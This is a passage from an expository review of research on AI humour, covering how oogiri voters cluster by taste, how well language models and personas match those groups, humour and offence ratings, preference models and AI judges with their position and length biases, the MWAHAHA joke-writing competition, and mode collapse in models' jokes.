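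*Who Laughs with Whom?* (2026), by Murakami, Kamigaito and colleagues at CyberAgent, the Nara Institute of Science and Technology and the Institute of Science Tokyo, uses votes from an oogiri site that avoids some of Bokete's problems. The site hides vote counts until voting ends, and each prompt in the paper's source data has about 96 answers. Users have up to three votes per prompt and may give more than one to the same answer.

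The researchers kept only users who had cast at least 100 votes, then dropped answers with fewer than three votes from those users. This left 908 prompts, 14,389 answers and 57,751 votes from 276 people, an average of about 209 votes per person.

They sorted the voters in four steps:

1. They represented each person as a list of 14,389 numbers, one per answer, giving how many votes that person had cast for it. Almost all of the numbers are zero.
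2. They reduced the weight of answers that many people had voted for, because a shared liking for a universal favourite reveals little about taste.
3. They compressed each list to 100 numbers that preserve the main patterns of who votes alike, and scaled the lists to equal length so that heavy voters wouldn't stand apart merely for voting more.
4. They ran K-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of groups so that each point is close to its group's centre. Two standard checks led them to choose seven groups.

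To find out what each group liked, the researchers described every answer by 45 features of its language, such as length and punctuation, and by 11 kinds of humour, such as wordplay and self-deprecation. GPT-5.1 assigned the kinds of humour. One researcher checked 110 of its labels and accepted 94.

When one answer got more votes from a group than another answer to the same prompt, each feature found only in the winner counted as beating each feature found only in the loser. The Bradley-Terry formula turned these results into a score for every feature. In Group 5, for example, internet slang scores 0.65 and surreal nonsense −0.23, so slang has a 71% chance of beating nonsense. In Group 4, the scores are −0.60 and −0.14, so the chance is 39%.

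The table combines these tastes with figures from the Japanese version of the paper (2026), which did not go through peer review. The last three columns show the correlation between each model's feature scores and the group's. A value of 1 means the scores rise and fall together, 0 means they have no linear relation, and a negative value means the model's scores tend to be higher where the group's are lower.

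| Group | Voters | Likes | Dislikes | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | Parentheses, dialogue, several sentences | Self-deprecation, nonsense | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 49 | Self-deprecation | Names repeated from the prompt | 0.03 | −0.28 | −0.16 |
| 2 | 39 | Self-deprecation, tiny stories | Names repeated from the prompt | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
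| 3 | 34 | Parentheses, trailing dots | Tiny stories, exaggeration | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 43 | Trailing dots, self-deprecation | Slang, exaggerated wording | −0.06 | −0.45 | −0.24 |
| 5 | 57 | Slang | Nonsense, very long answers | −0.36 | 0.02 | −0.19 |
| 6 | 29 | Nonsense, parody | Trailing dots, slang | −0.43 | −0.28 | −0.26 |
| All | 276 | Self-deprecation, wordplay | Exaggerated wording, nonsense | −0.22 | −0.36 | −0.26 |

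Some groups have opposite tastes. Self-deprecation scores 0.61 in Group 1 and −0.61 in Group 0. Wordplay is a safe choice but only mildly liked, with scores that are positive in all seven groups and never above 0.19.

The combined profile of all voters describes many of them badly. Its correlation with Groups 0, 3 and 5 is between −0.06 and 0.06, so jokes written for the average voter on this site would have no particular appeal to those groups. The three groups include the largest one and contain 116 of the 276 people, about two in five.

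The boundaries between the seven groups are blurry. Their silhouette score, which measures separation on a scale from −1 to 1, is 0.025. A score near 0 means that people are about as close to a neighbouring group as to their own, so the groups are better understood as divisions of a continuous range than as seven distinct kinds of person.

The method could also exaggerate the differences, because the researchers formed the groups and estimated their tastes from the same votes. They don't report a comparison with randomly formed groups. An earlier study, *Humor in Word Embeddings* (2019), sorted people into five groups by how funny they found individual words. It did compare its groups with ten million random regroupings, and found that two groups differed significantly in age and two in gender.

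Murakami and colleagues also point out that people vote on only some prompts, so two people with identical tastes who never voted on the same prompts would look unrelated. Some of the grouping may therefore reflect when people were active on the site. But timing alone seems unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one over self-deprecation.

The site doesn't publish its voters' ages or backgrounds, so nobody knows who is in each group. *Cards Against LLMs* found no evidence that agreement between players and models varied across sociodemographic groups, which gives some reason to doubt that such groups would differ demographically. But that finding is weak because half of the rounds had no player ID.

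### Which voters the models resemble

Murakami and colleagues gave the three models 897 of the prompts, each with about 16 answers, and asked them to choose the funniest. Each model did this three times, with the answers in a different order. The researchers then scored the features of the chosen answers as they had for people's choices.

None of the models' preferences matched those of the voters as a whole, and all three came closest to Group 0, the smallest group. The models resembled one another much more than they resembled any group of people. Correlations between models ranged from 0.74 to 0.86, while the highest correlation between two human groups was 0.41. A product team that used one of these models to check another's judgements of jokes would therefore get nearly the same judgements again.

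Length explains much of the models' resemblance to Group 0. Very long answers score −0.21 among all voters but between 0.34 and 0.51 among the models, and Group 0 also likes them slightly. Several features measure length, such as the number of characters, words and different words, so a shared preference for long answers counts several times in the correlation. Slang also scores between 0.42 and 0.65 among the models, but they still don't closely resemble Group 5, whose members like slang but dislike long answers.

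In *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor*, Sakabe, Kim and colleagues (2026) found another difference when they had people and models rate oogiri answers on six qualities. People prioritised empathy when judging funniness, while the models prioritised novelty. Murakami and colleagues object that this comparison averages all the human raters together. Their own results suggest that a small minority of voters may judge jokes much as the models do.

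People from outside the site don't share its taste very closely either. *Oogiri-Master* showed paid workers 100 pairs of answers, each with one of the site's favourites and an answer that had received no votes. The majority of 21 workers picked the favourite in only 59 pairs. Claude Opus 4 picked it in 70% and GPT-5 in 65%. Murakami and colleagues suspect that the workers differed from the site's users in age and interests. Low pay may also matter, since the workers earned half a yen per judgement, though they had to pass attention checks.

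These results are compatible with the negative correlations in the table because the two studies set different tasks. The models in the 2025 test had to separate a favourite from an answer that nobody had voted for, while those in the 2026 study chose among answers that had all received at least three votes from regular users. A model can tell failed jokes from successful ones and still rank the successful ones differently from most people.

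### What personas changed

Murakami and colleagues also told the models to judge as one of six people, a man or a woman aged 20, 45 or 65. The 45-year-old woman, for example, has an office job, a husband and two children, and knows older Japanese comedy. Gemini's correlation with Group 0 rose from 0.39 to 0.63 when it judged as her, and its correlation with Group 3 rose from 0.10 to 0.34 when it judged as the 20-year-old man, who knows internet slang. GPT-5.1's correlation with Group 2 rose from 0.36 to 0.49 when it judged as the 45-year-old man.

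The researchers conclude that personas can steer a model's taste towards a specific group, but the full results for Gemini suggest that it is hard to choose which group. All six personas, from the 20-year-old woman to the 65-year-old man, raised Gemini's correlation with Group 0, which remained its closest match with each persona. Its correlation with Group 6 stayed between −0.26 and −0.40. No persona made its correlation with voters as a whole positive, although the 65-year-old man came close, at −0.08.

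The other two models changed less. Feature scores for the 65-year-old woman and the 20-year-old man correlated at 0.83 in GPT-5.1 and 0.74 in Claude, compared with 0.49 in Gemini. GPT-5.1's correlation with Group 1 barely changed under any persona. Zhou and colleagues' caption study suggests that training on an audience's own choices would work better, but that requires a record of those choices for each audience.

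### Separate ratings for humour and offence

A joke that divides its audience may also offend part of it. *SemEval-2021 Task 7* (2021) describes HaHackathon, the first research competition to combine humour and offence detection. Meaney, Wilson and colleagues collected 10,000 English texts, some from Twitter, and had people rate humour and offence separately.

Raters judged 6,179 of the texts to be humorous. *UPB at SemEval-2021 Task 7* (2021), which describes one of the entries, reports that these texts averaged 2.24 out of 5 for humour, and that their averages followed a bell curve, with about two thirds between 1.7 and 2.8. A joke can score in that range because everyone found it passable, or because some people loved it and others hated it. The organisers therefore also labelled jokes as controversial if raters disagreed enough about how funny they were, and about 46% received that label.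 The competing systems were good at detecting humour, but Meaney and colleagues concluded that predicting controversy was harder. The oogiri study can be seen as a later attempt at the same problem, since it examines which people disagree as well as whether they do.

The offence ratings were mostly low. About 42% of the texts received no offence rating at all, and three quarters of the others averaged 1.55 out of 5 or less. But a text with a low average can still strongly offend some raters. An average of 1 could mean that every rater was slightly bothered, or that one in five gave the maximum and the rest saw nothing wrong. A developer who filters out only jokes with high averages would keep both kinds.

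Under the benign-violation theory, offensiveness and funniness need separate scales, because a joke has to break a norm to be funny at all. A bland remark breaks no norm and should score low on both, while a reader who is shocked by a joke and also enjoys it would score it high on both. In McGraw and Warren's church raffle experiment, disgust alone would not have predicted which group of readers was more amused.

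Humour and offence ratings also differ because a joke often amuses people other than those it hurts. A joke about a small minority can get a high humour score and a low offence score from a panel with hardly any members of that minority. Collecting the two ratings separately doesn't solve this, but it makes the trade-off between humour and offence visible. If raters only report which of two replies they prefer, each privately decides how much offence to accept for a funnier reply, and the developer never learns how they weighed the two. With separate ratings, the developer can set a limit on offence and pick the funniest joke below it, but then has to defend the limit and the choice of raters.

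### Missing records of when not to joke

None of this helps much with deciding when not to joke, as in the case of the pun sent to the mourner. Caption writers and oogiri players have already decided to be funny, and their audiences came to be amused. HaHackathon contains 3,821 texts that raters did not count as humorous, but those are texts without a joke, not records of moments when a joke would have been wrong. *Are We Benchmarking the Wrong Thing?*, an undated online discussion of a humour leaderboard, includes a suggestion to measure appropriateness separately from agreement with human choices.

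Register receives almost as little attention. The oogiri study records whether an answer uses polite or casual Japanese verb forms, and neither is among the three most liked or three most disliked features for any group. These features describe only the joke's own style, so they don't show whether a casual joke suits a polite question, which is the kind of match that OpenAI's greeting example describes.

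The cultural range is also narrow. The caption ratings come from people who follow an American magazine's contest, and the oogiri votes come from regulars on one Japanese site. Murakami and colleagues suggest that the answer "Mount Fuji" might amuse Japanese voters because of what they all know about it. Neither dataset can show how formal people in different countries expect an assistant's replies to be, or whether teasing that seems friendly in one country is rude in another.

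To fill the gap, researchers could place the same joke in several conversations, alongside a plain reply, and ask people which reply the assistant should have given. They would need to record who the judges were and whether they already knew the joke. The conversations should include some where any joke would be a mistake and some less clear cases, such as a user making a grim joke about their own illness. Most judges would still have to imagine the situation, as McGraw's students imagined a friend's mishap, because it would be unethical to send puns to recently bereaved people to study their reactions.

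## Scoring humour with preference models, AI judges and contests

The simplest way to turn a divided audience's choices into scores is to pool them all and learn one reward from them.

### Two audiences, one score

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of raters belong to a group whose members prefer joke A to joke B with probability 0.8, and the rest prefer A with probability 0.1. The pooled preference for A is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a preference of p corresponds to a score gap of log(p / (1 − p)).

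| Raters | Probability of preferring A | A's score minus B's |
|---|---|---|
| First group (60%) | 0.80 | +1.39 |
| Second group (40%) | 0.10 | −2.20 |
| Everyone pooled | 0.52 | +0.08 |

The jokes have almost the same pooled score, but each group clearly prefers one of them. The pooled gap also differs from the weighted average of the groups' own gaps, which is about −0.05 and would put B slightly ahead.

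Training can still turn this near-tie into a strong tendency to tell one joke. If the reference model is equally likely to tell either joke and β is 0.05, the trained model will tell A about 83% of the time. A model that always told A would give people the joke they prefer 52% of the time. A model that was given each person's group and chose accordingly would do so 84% of the time.

To get closer to 84%, a developer can condition the score on the audience. The reward model then computes r(x, y, a), where a describes the audience, and every recorded choice has a label for the person who made it. The Bradley-Terry formula stays the same, except that it compares two jokes for one audience. In the example, the reward model would learn a gap of +1.39 for one value of a and −2.20 for the other.

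The assistant can choose between A and B without being sure which group the user belongs to. If the probability that a user belongs to the first group is q, the chance that the user prefers A is 0.1 + 0.7q, which is above 50% when q is above about 57%. In the example, q starts at 60%, so even weak evidence, such as the user's silence after the last joke of the same kind, could make B the better choice.

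The first problem with this remedy is that it needs a lot of data. Measuring one group's preference between two jokes to within five percentage points can take about 385 independent judgements, and each additional group needs its own. A reward model can get by with fewer if it learns a common score from everyone and adds a correction for each group, which stays small until that group has supplied enough choices. But a group with few raters then gets roughly the majority's taste, which the developer was trying to avoid.

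The second drawback is the loss of privacy. *Crossing the Line* (2020), by J. A. Meaney, later an organiser of HaHackathon, proposed recording the demographics of people who rate humour, so that researchers could group the ratings sensibly instead of averaging them all. This is reasonable in a study whose participants have agreed to it. *Cards Against LLMs* used an optional survey that let players state their gender, sexual orientation, race, politics, country and US state. An assistant that used demographics to choose jokes would have to ask users for these facts or guess them, and a wrong guess could offend a user more than the joke itself.

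It might not gain much in return, since the card study found no evidence that models matched some of these groups better than others. An assistant could instead use a user's reactions to earlier jokes, as the oogiri study grouped people by their votes, or let users choose a style. Reactions are also personal data, but they are closer to what the developer needs to know.

### A judge trained on one audience

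Zhou and colleagues applied a simple form of this remedy in their study of *New Yorker* captions. They trained a model on the choices of a single audience, so it needed no audience label. They divided judging a caption into three tasks: seeing what is in the cartoon, understanding the joke and knowing what that audience likes.

For the first task, the model received two descriptions of each cartoon, one of its literal contents and one of whatever was odd about it. Human reviewers pointed out errors in GPT-4o's literal descriptions, and GPT-4o rewrote them until they were accurate. For the second task, o1-preview explained why each caption was funny. Its instructions called every caption the winning one, so it made the best case it could even for dull captions. A humour expert found that more than 85% of the explanations captured the joke. The quality of the explanations mattered, because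 GPT-4o's own explanations lowered its accuracy from 73% to 71%.

For the third task, Zhou and colleagues used plain supervised fine-tuning. For each training cartoon, they drew ten pairs that matched a caption from the top ten with one ranked around 1,000th, and ten closer pairs with captions ranked around 30th and 300th. They trained GPT-4o to answer with the letter of the caption that the crowd had ranked higher. On the pairs with the wider gap in rank, it reached 79.4% accuracy without explanations and 82.4% with them. With prompting alone, GPT-4o had reached 67.3% in the same comparison, and o1, the best prompted model, had reached 69% even with explanations. Training on the crowd's choices therefore improved accuracy far more than adding explanations did.

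The 5,580 training pairs are a small dataset for the field, and all the experiments cost about $4,000. But each pair came from a ranking based on hundreds of thousands of ratings. A developer who collected 5,580 single choices from a new audience would have much noisier labels. The five experts' choices give some idea of the noise, since on average they disagreed with the crowd on 22% of the wider pairs.

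The claim of "expert-level" accuracy also depends on the task the experts were given. They were told to pick the funniest caption, whereas the model had been trained to predict the crowd's ranking. On the wider pairs, a majority vote of the experts scored 84%, slightly above the model, with a margin of error of about five points. According to one caption in the paper, the model beat the best expert, but in the numbers beside it that expert is about three points ahead. On the closer pairs, the best expert scored 68% and the model 63%.

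Describing the audience in a prompt would be much cheaper, but the results were erratic. With no persona, o3-mini scored 70%, and all nine personas lowered its score, to between 58% and 67%. Eight of the nine raised the score of a Gemini 2.0 model, but its score without a persona was 47%, which is worse than guessing. These models are now old, but the results still give developers reason to check any audience description against choices the audience has actually made.

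### Seventeen features of a joke

Tikhonov and Ivanov, in a paper subtitled "Humor Is an Audience", built a preference model whose learned preferences developers can inspect, unlike those of a model that answers only "A" or "B". Part of their data came from Humor Arena, a website where visitors compare one-liners written by different language models. They released 2,543 of these comparisons, from 391 sessions. They also used jokes with votes from Reddit, and a collection of human-written and generated jokes that people recruited through the company Scale AI had compared.

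They first asked a language model for seven to ten short descriptions of how the two jokes in each training pair differed, which produced several thousand in total. They then clustered similar descriptions, discarded small clusters and merged duplicates, which left 17 features. These include a clear punchline, economy of words, self-deprecation and dark humour.

For each new pair, a language model judges which joke fits each feature better. In one example, the first joke is about someone who claims to know all the digits of pi but always forgets the order, and the second is about a friend whose fear of pi is irrational. On a scale where 1 favours the first joke and 0 the second, the pair scores 1.0 for natural dialogue, 0.85 for self-deprecation, 0.05 for economy of words and 0.0 for wordplay. A regression then estimates from people's choices how much each feature should count, and drops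 features that add little. If the weights reward dark humour, the developer can see this and change them.

The table gives the share of human choices that each version predicted. The first three rows show preference models trained on one dataset and tested on all three. The last row shows an AI judge that received only the two jokes and the question of which was better.

| Training data | Reddit | Scale AI | Humor Arena |
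|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 83% | 52% | 51% |
| Scale AI | 72% | 64% | 66% |
| Humor Arena | 61% | 61% | 77% |
| None (plain AI judge) | 41% | 32% | 37% |

The preference model trained on Reddit did well on Reddit but barely better than guessing on the other datasets. The model trained on Scale AI data had the weakest result on its own data but transferred best, scoring slightly higher on Humor Arena than on Scale AI data. Tikhonov and Ivanov conclude that only some preferences carry over between communities. They found that a clear punchline and subverted expectations mattered in all three datasets.

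Their title attributes the differences to the audience, but the jokes and the way of recording a choice also varied between the datasets. For example, Reddit's jokes come from people, while Humor Arena's come from language models. To measure the effect of the audience alone, researchers would have to show the same pairs to all three groups of raters.

The last row of the table is also hard to interpret. With two options, guessing scores 50%, and reversing all of the AI judge's answers would score 59%, 68% and 63%. On the Scale AI data, that would beat the preference model trained on that data. Tikhonov and Ivanov don't explain why the judge did worse than guessing on all three datasets. Its preferences may have been the opposite of the raters', but a fault in running the test or counting the answers seems at least as likely. These scores are therefore poor evidence that the 17 features are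 better than simply asking a good model.

There is better evidence that comparing jokes works better than scoring them one at a time. When the language model rated each joke separately on the 17 features, the resulting predictions were right 63%, 58% and 45% of the time. Pairwise comparison was more accurate on every dataset. It takes more computation, because 50 candidate jokes form 1,225 pairs, so Tikhonov and Ivanov compared only some of the pairs and inferred the rest of the ranking.

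Despite the paper's title, the preference model has no input for the audience. Tikhonov and Ivanov had to decide which of their datasets best represented the people who would judge their jokes in a competition. They had hoped to learn from the votes in its trial round, but the organisers' workflow didn't allow it, so they used Humor Arena instead. Humor Arena has too little data for many separate audiences. Dividing its 2,543 comparisons among seven groups, the number the oogiri study found, would leave about 363 per group, before removing ties.

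### MWAHAHA and its voters

*SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition, MWAHAHA, as the first shared task on general-purpose humour generation. In its main part, computer systems wrote short jokes in English, Spanish and Chinese. Each joke had to either relate to a given news headline or contain two given words that rarely occur together. According to the competition's website, *MWAHAHA* (SemEval, 2025), these constraints were meant to make it hard to find a ready-made joke online. In the other part, systems wrote English captions of up to 20 words for short animated images. In one version, they also received an opening for the caption.

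The organisers released prompts but no examples of good jokes, and teams could use any public data or model. Voters saw two outputs for the same prompt and chose the funnier. Anyone online could vote, and, according to MWAHAHA's *Results* page, the organisers also paid raters from the recruitment site Prolific. Chiruzzo (2026), in *Submission List, Annotation, and Paper Submission*, told teams that nobody who had entered a system could vote in the final round, which ran until 21 February 2026.

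The organisers used a Bradley-Terry model to turn the votes into ratings like those used in chess. They then recalculated the ratings on random resamples of the votes to get a 95% confidence interval for each rating. A system's rank depended on how many others were significantly better, so many systems could share first place.

Thirty-seven teams entered the final round. The organisers' baseline, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with simple prompts, tied for first in every part. Most of the elaborate systems that beat its rating did so only marginally, with overlapping intervals. *RAGthoven at SemEval-2026 Task 1* describes a system that planned a joke using ideas from a collection of existing jokes, wrote several versions, criticised them and picked a winner. After ten rounds of experiments, it shared first place with the baseline in all three languages. Tikhonov and Ivanov's system came first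 in English and Chinese and second in Spanish. In *Clarification Regarding Competition Ranking* (2026), an exchange on the competition's mailing list, Castro told one team that its system shared first place with eight others.

Systems that share first place may still differ in how funny they are. Tikhonov and Ivanov's English rating was 1041, with an interval from 1009 to 1064. On the usual chess rating scale, a lead as large as that interval's width, 55 points, means winning about 58% of the time. A joke-writing method could therefore have a modest but real advantage that the ranks don't reflect. The results support Castro and colleagues' conclusion that elaborate methods have not yet been shown to work better than a strong model with a simple prompt.

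The organisers' *Results of the Eval Trial phase* (2025) shows one exception, an English entry rated 1282 against the baseline's 1096, with intervals well apart. These ratings imply that the entry would beat the baseline about three times in four. Some of the lead may be luck, because the organisers kept only each participant's highest-rated submission. The list for the larger final round has no entry under the same username, so the lead wasn't tested there.

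The ranks also don't always measure what a model can do by itself. Arora, Arowolo and Hoblitzell (2026), in *BAHAHA at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, generated up to 50 candidates per prompt, chose among them using automatic ranking and human judgement, and came second in Chinese. The rules allowed this, and a comedy writer would work in much the same way, but an assistant in a live conversation has no person to choose among its drafts before it replies.

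Human votes take weeks to collect, and other researchers have reused the competition's prompts for automatic rankings. *HumorRank* (2026) runs a tournament on 300 of these prompts and 400 of other kinds, and *HumorGen* (2026) ranks 15 models on 50 headlines, with a Llama model as the judge. The reliability of these rankings depends on how closely the AI judge's choices match those of human voters.

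### Five models play a party game

*Cards Against LLMs* compared models with people playing Cards Against Humanity online for fun. Each round gave the player a sentence with a blank and ten cards to fill it. The researchers excluded rounds in which the player took under ten seconds or over two minutes, and sampled 4,947 of the rest. Between January and March 2026, they had Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 play each of these rounds twice, with the cards in a different random order each time. The models were free to be profane and politically incorrect.

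The models picked the player's card between 13% and 18% of the time, with Claude the highest. All of them beat random guessing, but none reached the roughly 19% achieved by picking the card with the best record. This second comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the cards' records came from 84,110 other rounds that the models were not given.

Any two models agreed with each other more often, 21% to 45% of the time. The researchers conclude that the models share a sense of humour that differs from people's. The agreement among models is clear, but the difference from people is less certain, because each round records only one player's choice and nobody knows how often two players would agree.

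Suppose, for example, that 20% of players would choose the most popular card in a round and the rest would split evenly among the other nine. A perfect forecaster would always name the popular card and be right 20% of the time, but two randomly chosen players would agree only about 11% of the time. If real rounds were like this, a model that matched players 15% of the time would agree with a typical player more often than another player would. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the models' failures from differences in taste. Having a second player choose cards in even a few hundred of the rounds would have helped.

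The cards the models chose are better evidence of a difference. Bodily humour featured in 31% to 40% of the choices of every model except GPT-5.2, compared with 21% of the players' choices. Players picked cards about politics and society 14% of the time and cards about identity 10% of the time, roughly twice as often as the models did. The researchers suspect that safety training steers models away from these subjects, which would fit the pattern, but they didn't test any model before and after that training.

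Gemini also gave no usable answer in 280 rounds, probably because of its content filters. The researchers dropped every round that any model failed to answer, so the comparison may leave out some of the most offensive material.

### Order, length and familiar style

All five models favoured some card positions over others. The researchers had shuffled the cards, so a model that judged only the jokes would have picked each of the ten positions about equally often. DeepSeek favoured the third card, Grok the last and Claude the early ones. The published test statistics imply that a position's share of picks typically differed from 10% by a little under 2 percentage points for Gemini and more than 4 for DeepSeek.

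Many answers changed when the cards were shuffled. Grok chose the same card in both runs 63% of the time, and GPT-5.2 did so 50% of the time. Some of the changes were due to chance, because the models ran with a setting that makes their answers vary at random. A third run with the original order would have shown how much of the inconsistency came from chance and how much from the order.

Position has a stronger effect when two jokes are close in rating. Suppose an AI judge rates joke A 0.3 points above joke B on the Bradley-Terry scale but adds 0.5 to whichever joke comes first. It chooses A 69% of the time when A is first and 45% of the time when A is second. Showing every pair in both orders reveals this bias, and averaging the two score gaps (+0.8 and −0.2) recovers the true gap of 0.3. Showing each pair only once, in random order, is fair on average but adds noise to every comparison.

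Swapping the order of two jokes does not correct a judge's bias towards longer ones. In the oogiri study, all three models favoured very long answers that voters as a whole disliked. A developer can check for this bias by looking only at pairs in which people preferred the shorter joke. A judge that always picks the longer joke will get all of these wrong, however good its overall score. Limiting both jokes to the same length also works, though it excludes jokes that need a slow build-up.

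A judge's preference for its own style is the hardest of these biases to prove, because its own model's jokes may really be better. Suppose a judge gives jokes from its own model a 70% win rate, people give them 55%, and judges from other companies give them 68%. Only two of the 15 points separating the judge from people then look like favouritism, and the other 13 reflect a preference that the models share. A panel of different AI judges would remove the two points but leave the other 13, so it can't replace human votes here.

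These biases do more harm in training than in a leaderboard. A length bias puts a few models in the wrong order on a leaderboard, but a model trained against the same judge will learn to write longer jokes. The preference model with 17 features is also exposed to such biases, because it still relies on a language model to judge which joke has the clearer punchline. Tikhonov and Ivanov acknowledge the circularity and hope that fitting the weights to human choices will remove it. Although fitting can correct a feature that counts for too much, it can't restore information that the language model missed.

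### What a sound test needs

A test of humour should first state who its raters are. MWAHAHA's ratings combine votes from anyone who found the website with votes from paid raters, and the two groups may find different things funny. Publishing separate results for each group would require no extra votes, though the confidence intervals would be wider. A test with too few raters to divide should at least report how often they disagreed, so that readers can tell whether a middling rating reflects indifference or divided opinion.

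It also needs human judges and writers to compare the models with. The human judge should be a second member of the same audience, whose agreement with the first shows how well any judge could do. The human writers should work under the same constraints as the models. MWAHAHA's ratings place systems only relative to one another, so the top system might be as good as a professional comedian or just the best of 37 weak systems. Tikhonov and Ivanov point out that comparisons with human jokes are often unfair to the models, because comedians or online audiences have already filtered the human jokes, while the models' jokes are unfiltered.

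Evaluations should also include simple rules as baselines. *Are We Benchmarking the Wrong Thing?* suggests checking that a model isn't just picking the first answer, the longest, the crudest or the one on a particular topic. *Cards Against LLMs* did something similar by predicting each model's choice from a card's position and topics, without using the sentence the card was supposed to complete. The predictions were right 36% of the time for Grok and 17% for GPT-5.2. Grok's choices therefore depended quite heavily on something other than how well the card fitted the sentence. People's choices partly do too, as the success of the popularity method suggests.

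Copied jokes are a separate problem, because voters can't be expected to recognise every old joke. MWAHAHA's rare word pairs make exact copying difficult, but a system can still fit new words into an old formula. Tikhonov and Ivanov removed near-duplicates from their own candidates, which prevents repetition within the pool but doesn't detect jokes copied from elsewhere. A thorough check would search existing collections for jokes with the same wording or structure. This matters especially for a system such as RAGthoven, which consults a joke collection before it writes. Borrowing a mechanism is normal in comedy, so the check needs a stated rule about how much borrowing is too much.

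Finally, a test for an assistant must include conversations in which it should not joke, which existing datasets lack. Even a vote of "both bad" in Humor Arena means only that those two jokes failed. Suppose people would welcome a joke in 20 of 100 conversations. One assistant jokes in all 100, and another jokes in 15 of the 20 and 2 of the other 80. If raters compare only the jokes, the first assistant can win easily. If they can also choose a plain reply, they will record 80 unwelcome jokes from the first assistant, and 2 unwelcome jokes and 5 missed chances from the second. Testers should report these two kinds of error separately and examine the worst cases individually, because sending a pun to someone whose father has just died is far worse than missing a chance to joke about a podcast.

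## Why general training makes jokes and style uniform

A model that repeats the same few jokes can still get a high rating in a contest that compares jokes two at a time. Jentzsch and Kersting (2023), in *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, tested ChatGPT for such repetition in early 2023 by asking it for a joke a thousand times. They used ten wordings, such as "I would love to hear a joke", and opened a new conversation each time. One wording tended to produce several jokes at once, which brought the total to 1,008. Over 90% of these were the same 25 jokes.

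The most common joke, with 140 appearances, was about a scarecrow who wins an award for being outstanding in his field. The next three were about a tomato that blushes at the salad dressing, a maths book with too many problems, and atoms that make up everything. These four accounted for about half of the total, so two people who each asked for one joke had roughly a 7% chance of getting the same one.

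All 25 jokes were already online in the same wording. When ChatGPT departed from them, the result often made no sense. In one of the 25, a man puts his money in the freezer because he wants cold hard cash. In a variant, he puts it in the blender because he wants to make time fly, which would work only if he had put in a watch. Jentzsch and Kersting had suspected that ChatGPT was picking from a fixed list, but some jokes appeared far more often than others, which was evidence against a random draw from such a list.

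### Sameness within and between models

Mode collapse, the narrowing of a model's outputs to a few typical answers, has outlasted that version of ChatGPT. *PRISM* (2026), which proposes a way to draw more varied outputs from models, still treats it as a general problem of models trained beyond the basic stage.

The best-known recent measurements come from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025). *Artificial Hivemind* sampled 50 replies from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests based on what real users had typed, and reported 25 models in detail. Another model converted each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. Unrelated texts have a similarity score close to 0, and identical texts score 1. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its replies was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity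 between replies from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

Whether 0.8 is high depends on the comparison. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) note that the original study compared it with replies to unrelated requests, which score about 0.11. Two replies to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary, even when their ideas differ. Using the original study's data, Schaeffer and colleagues examined pairs of replies that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Half of these pairs scored above about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains under the stricter comparison.

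Neither study has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and a group of people asked for a metaphor for time might do so nearly as often as the models. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected most submissions came from language models and discarded them.

They also counted ideas directly in 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the replies and a sculptor, the next most common image, in 18.4% (some replies offered several metaphors). Many other comparisons appeared less often. ChatGPT's jokes followed a similar pattern in 2023, with a few repeated often and many told rarely.

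Models from different companies can still be told apart. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), reviews by six models formed separate stylistic clusters. Two models can choose the same river and describe it in recognisably different prose. Models' humour also overlaps only partly, since any two of the models that played Cards Against Humanity chose different cards in more than half of the rounds.

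### How a taste for the familiar narrows the output

One explanation puts the blame on the raters. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process, and that this typicality bias gets into preference data. Their measure of familiarity is how probable a text is under a model that has had only basic training. They write the reward that a reward model learns as

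r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y|x)

where r_true is how good the reply really is and α is the strength of the bias. They also include a noise term that depends only on the conversation, which makes no difference to the choice between replies.

As described earlier, training with a penalty of weight β multiplies the reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β). The bias contributes exp((α/β) · log π_ref), which is π_ref raised to the power α/β. Combining it with the π_ref already in the solution gives

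π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp( r_true(x, y) / β )

If α is zero, equally good jokes keep the proportions they had in the reference model. Any positive α makes the exponent greater than 1, which shifts probability towards the jokes that were already more common. Suppose three jokes are equally good and have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and the squared probabilities are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing each by their sum, 0.46, gives the middle column below.

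| Joke | Before training | α = β | α = 4β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarecrow | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Tomato | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| A newer joke | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |

The scarecrow joke wins even though nobody thinks it is funnier. A fresh joke that starts out much less probable is at an even greater disadvantage. In the earlier example, where the joke was a million times less probable than a plain reply and β was 0.1, an α of 0.1 raises the preference the joke needs from about four to one to about sixteen to one.

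Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of replies to the same request with equal correctness ratings, and found that the more probable reply tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 when they used one base model to measure familiarity and 0.65 when they used another, each with a margin of 0.07.

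This is good evidence that raters of ordinary answers favour probable text, but it doesn't establish that the preference is a bias. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and the clearer one may be both more probable and more helpful. The evidence also doesn't cover jokes. A rater who has heard the scarecrow joke many times may well mark it down for being familiar, so α could be smaller for jokes, or even negative.

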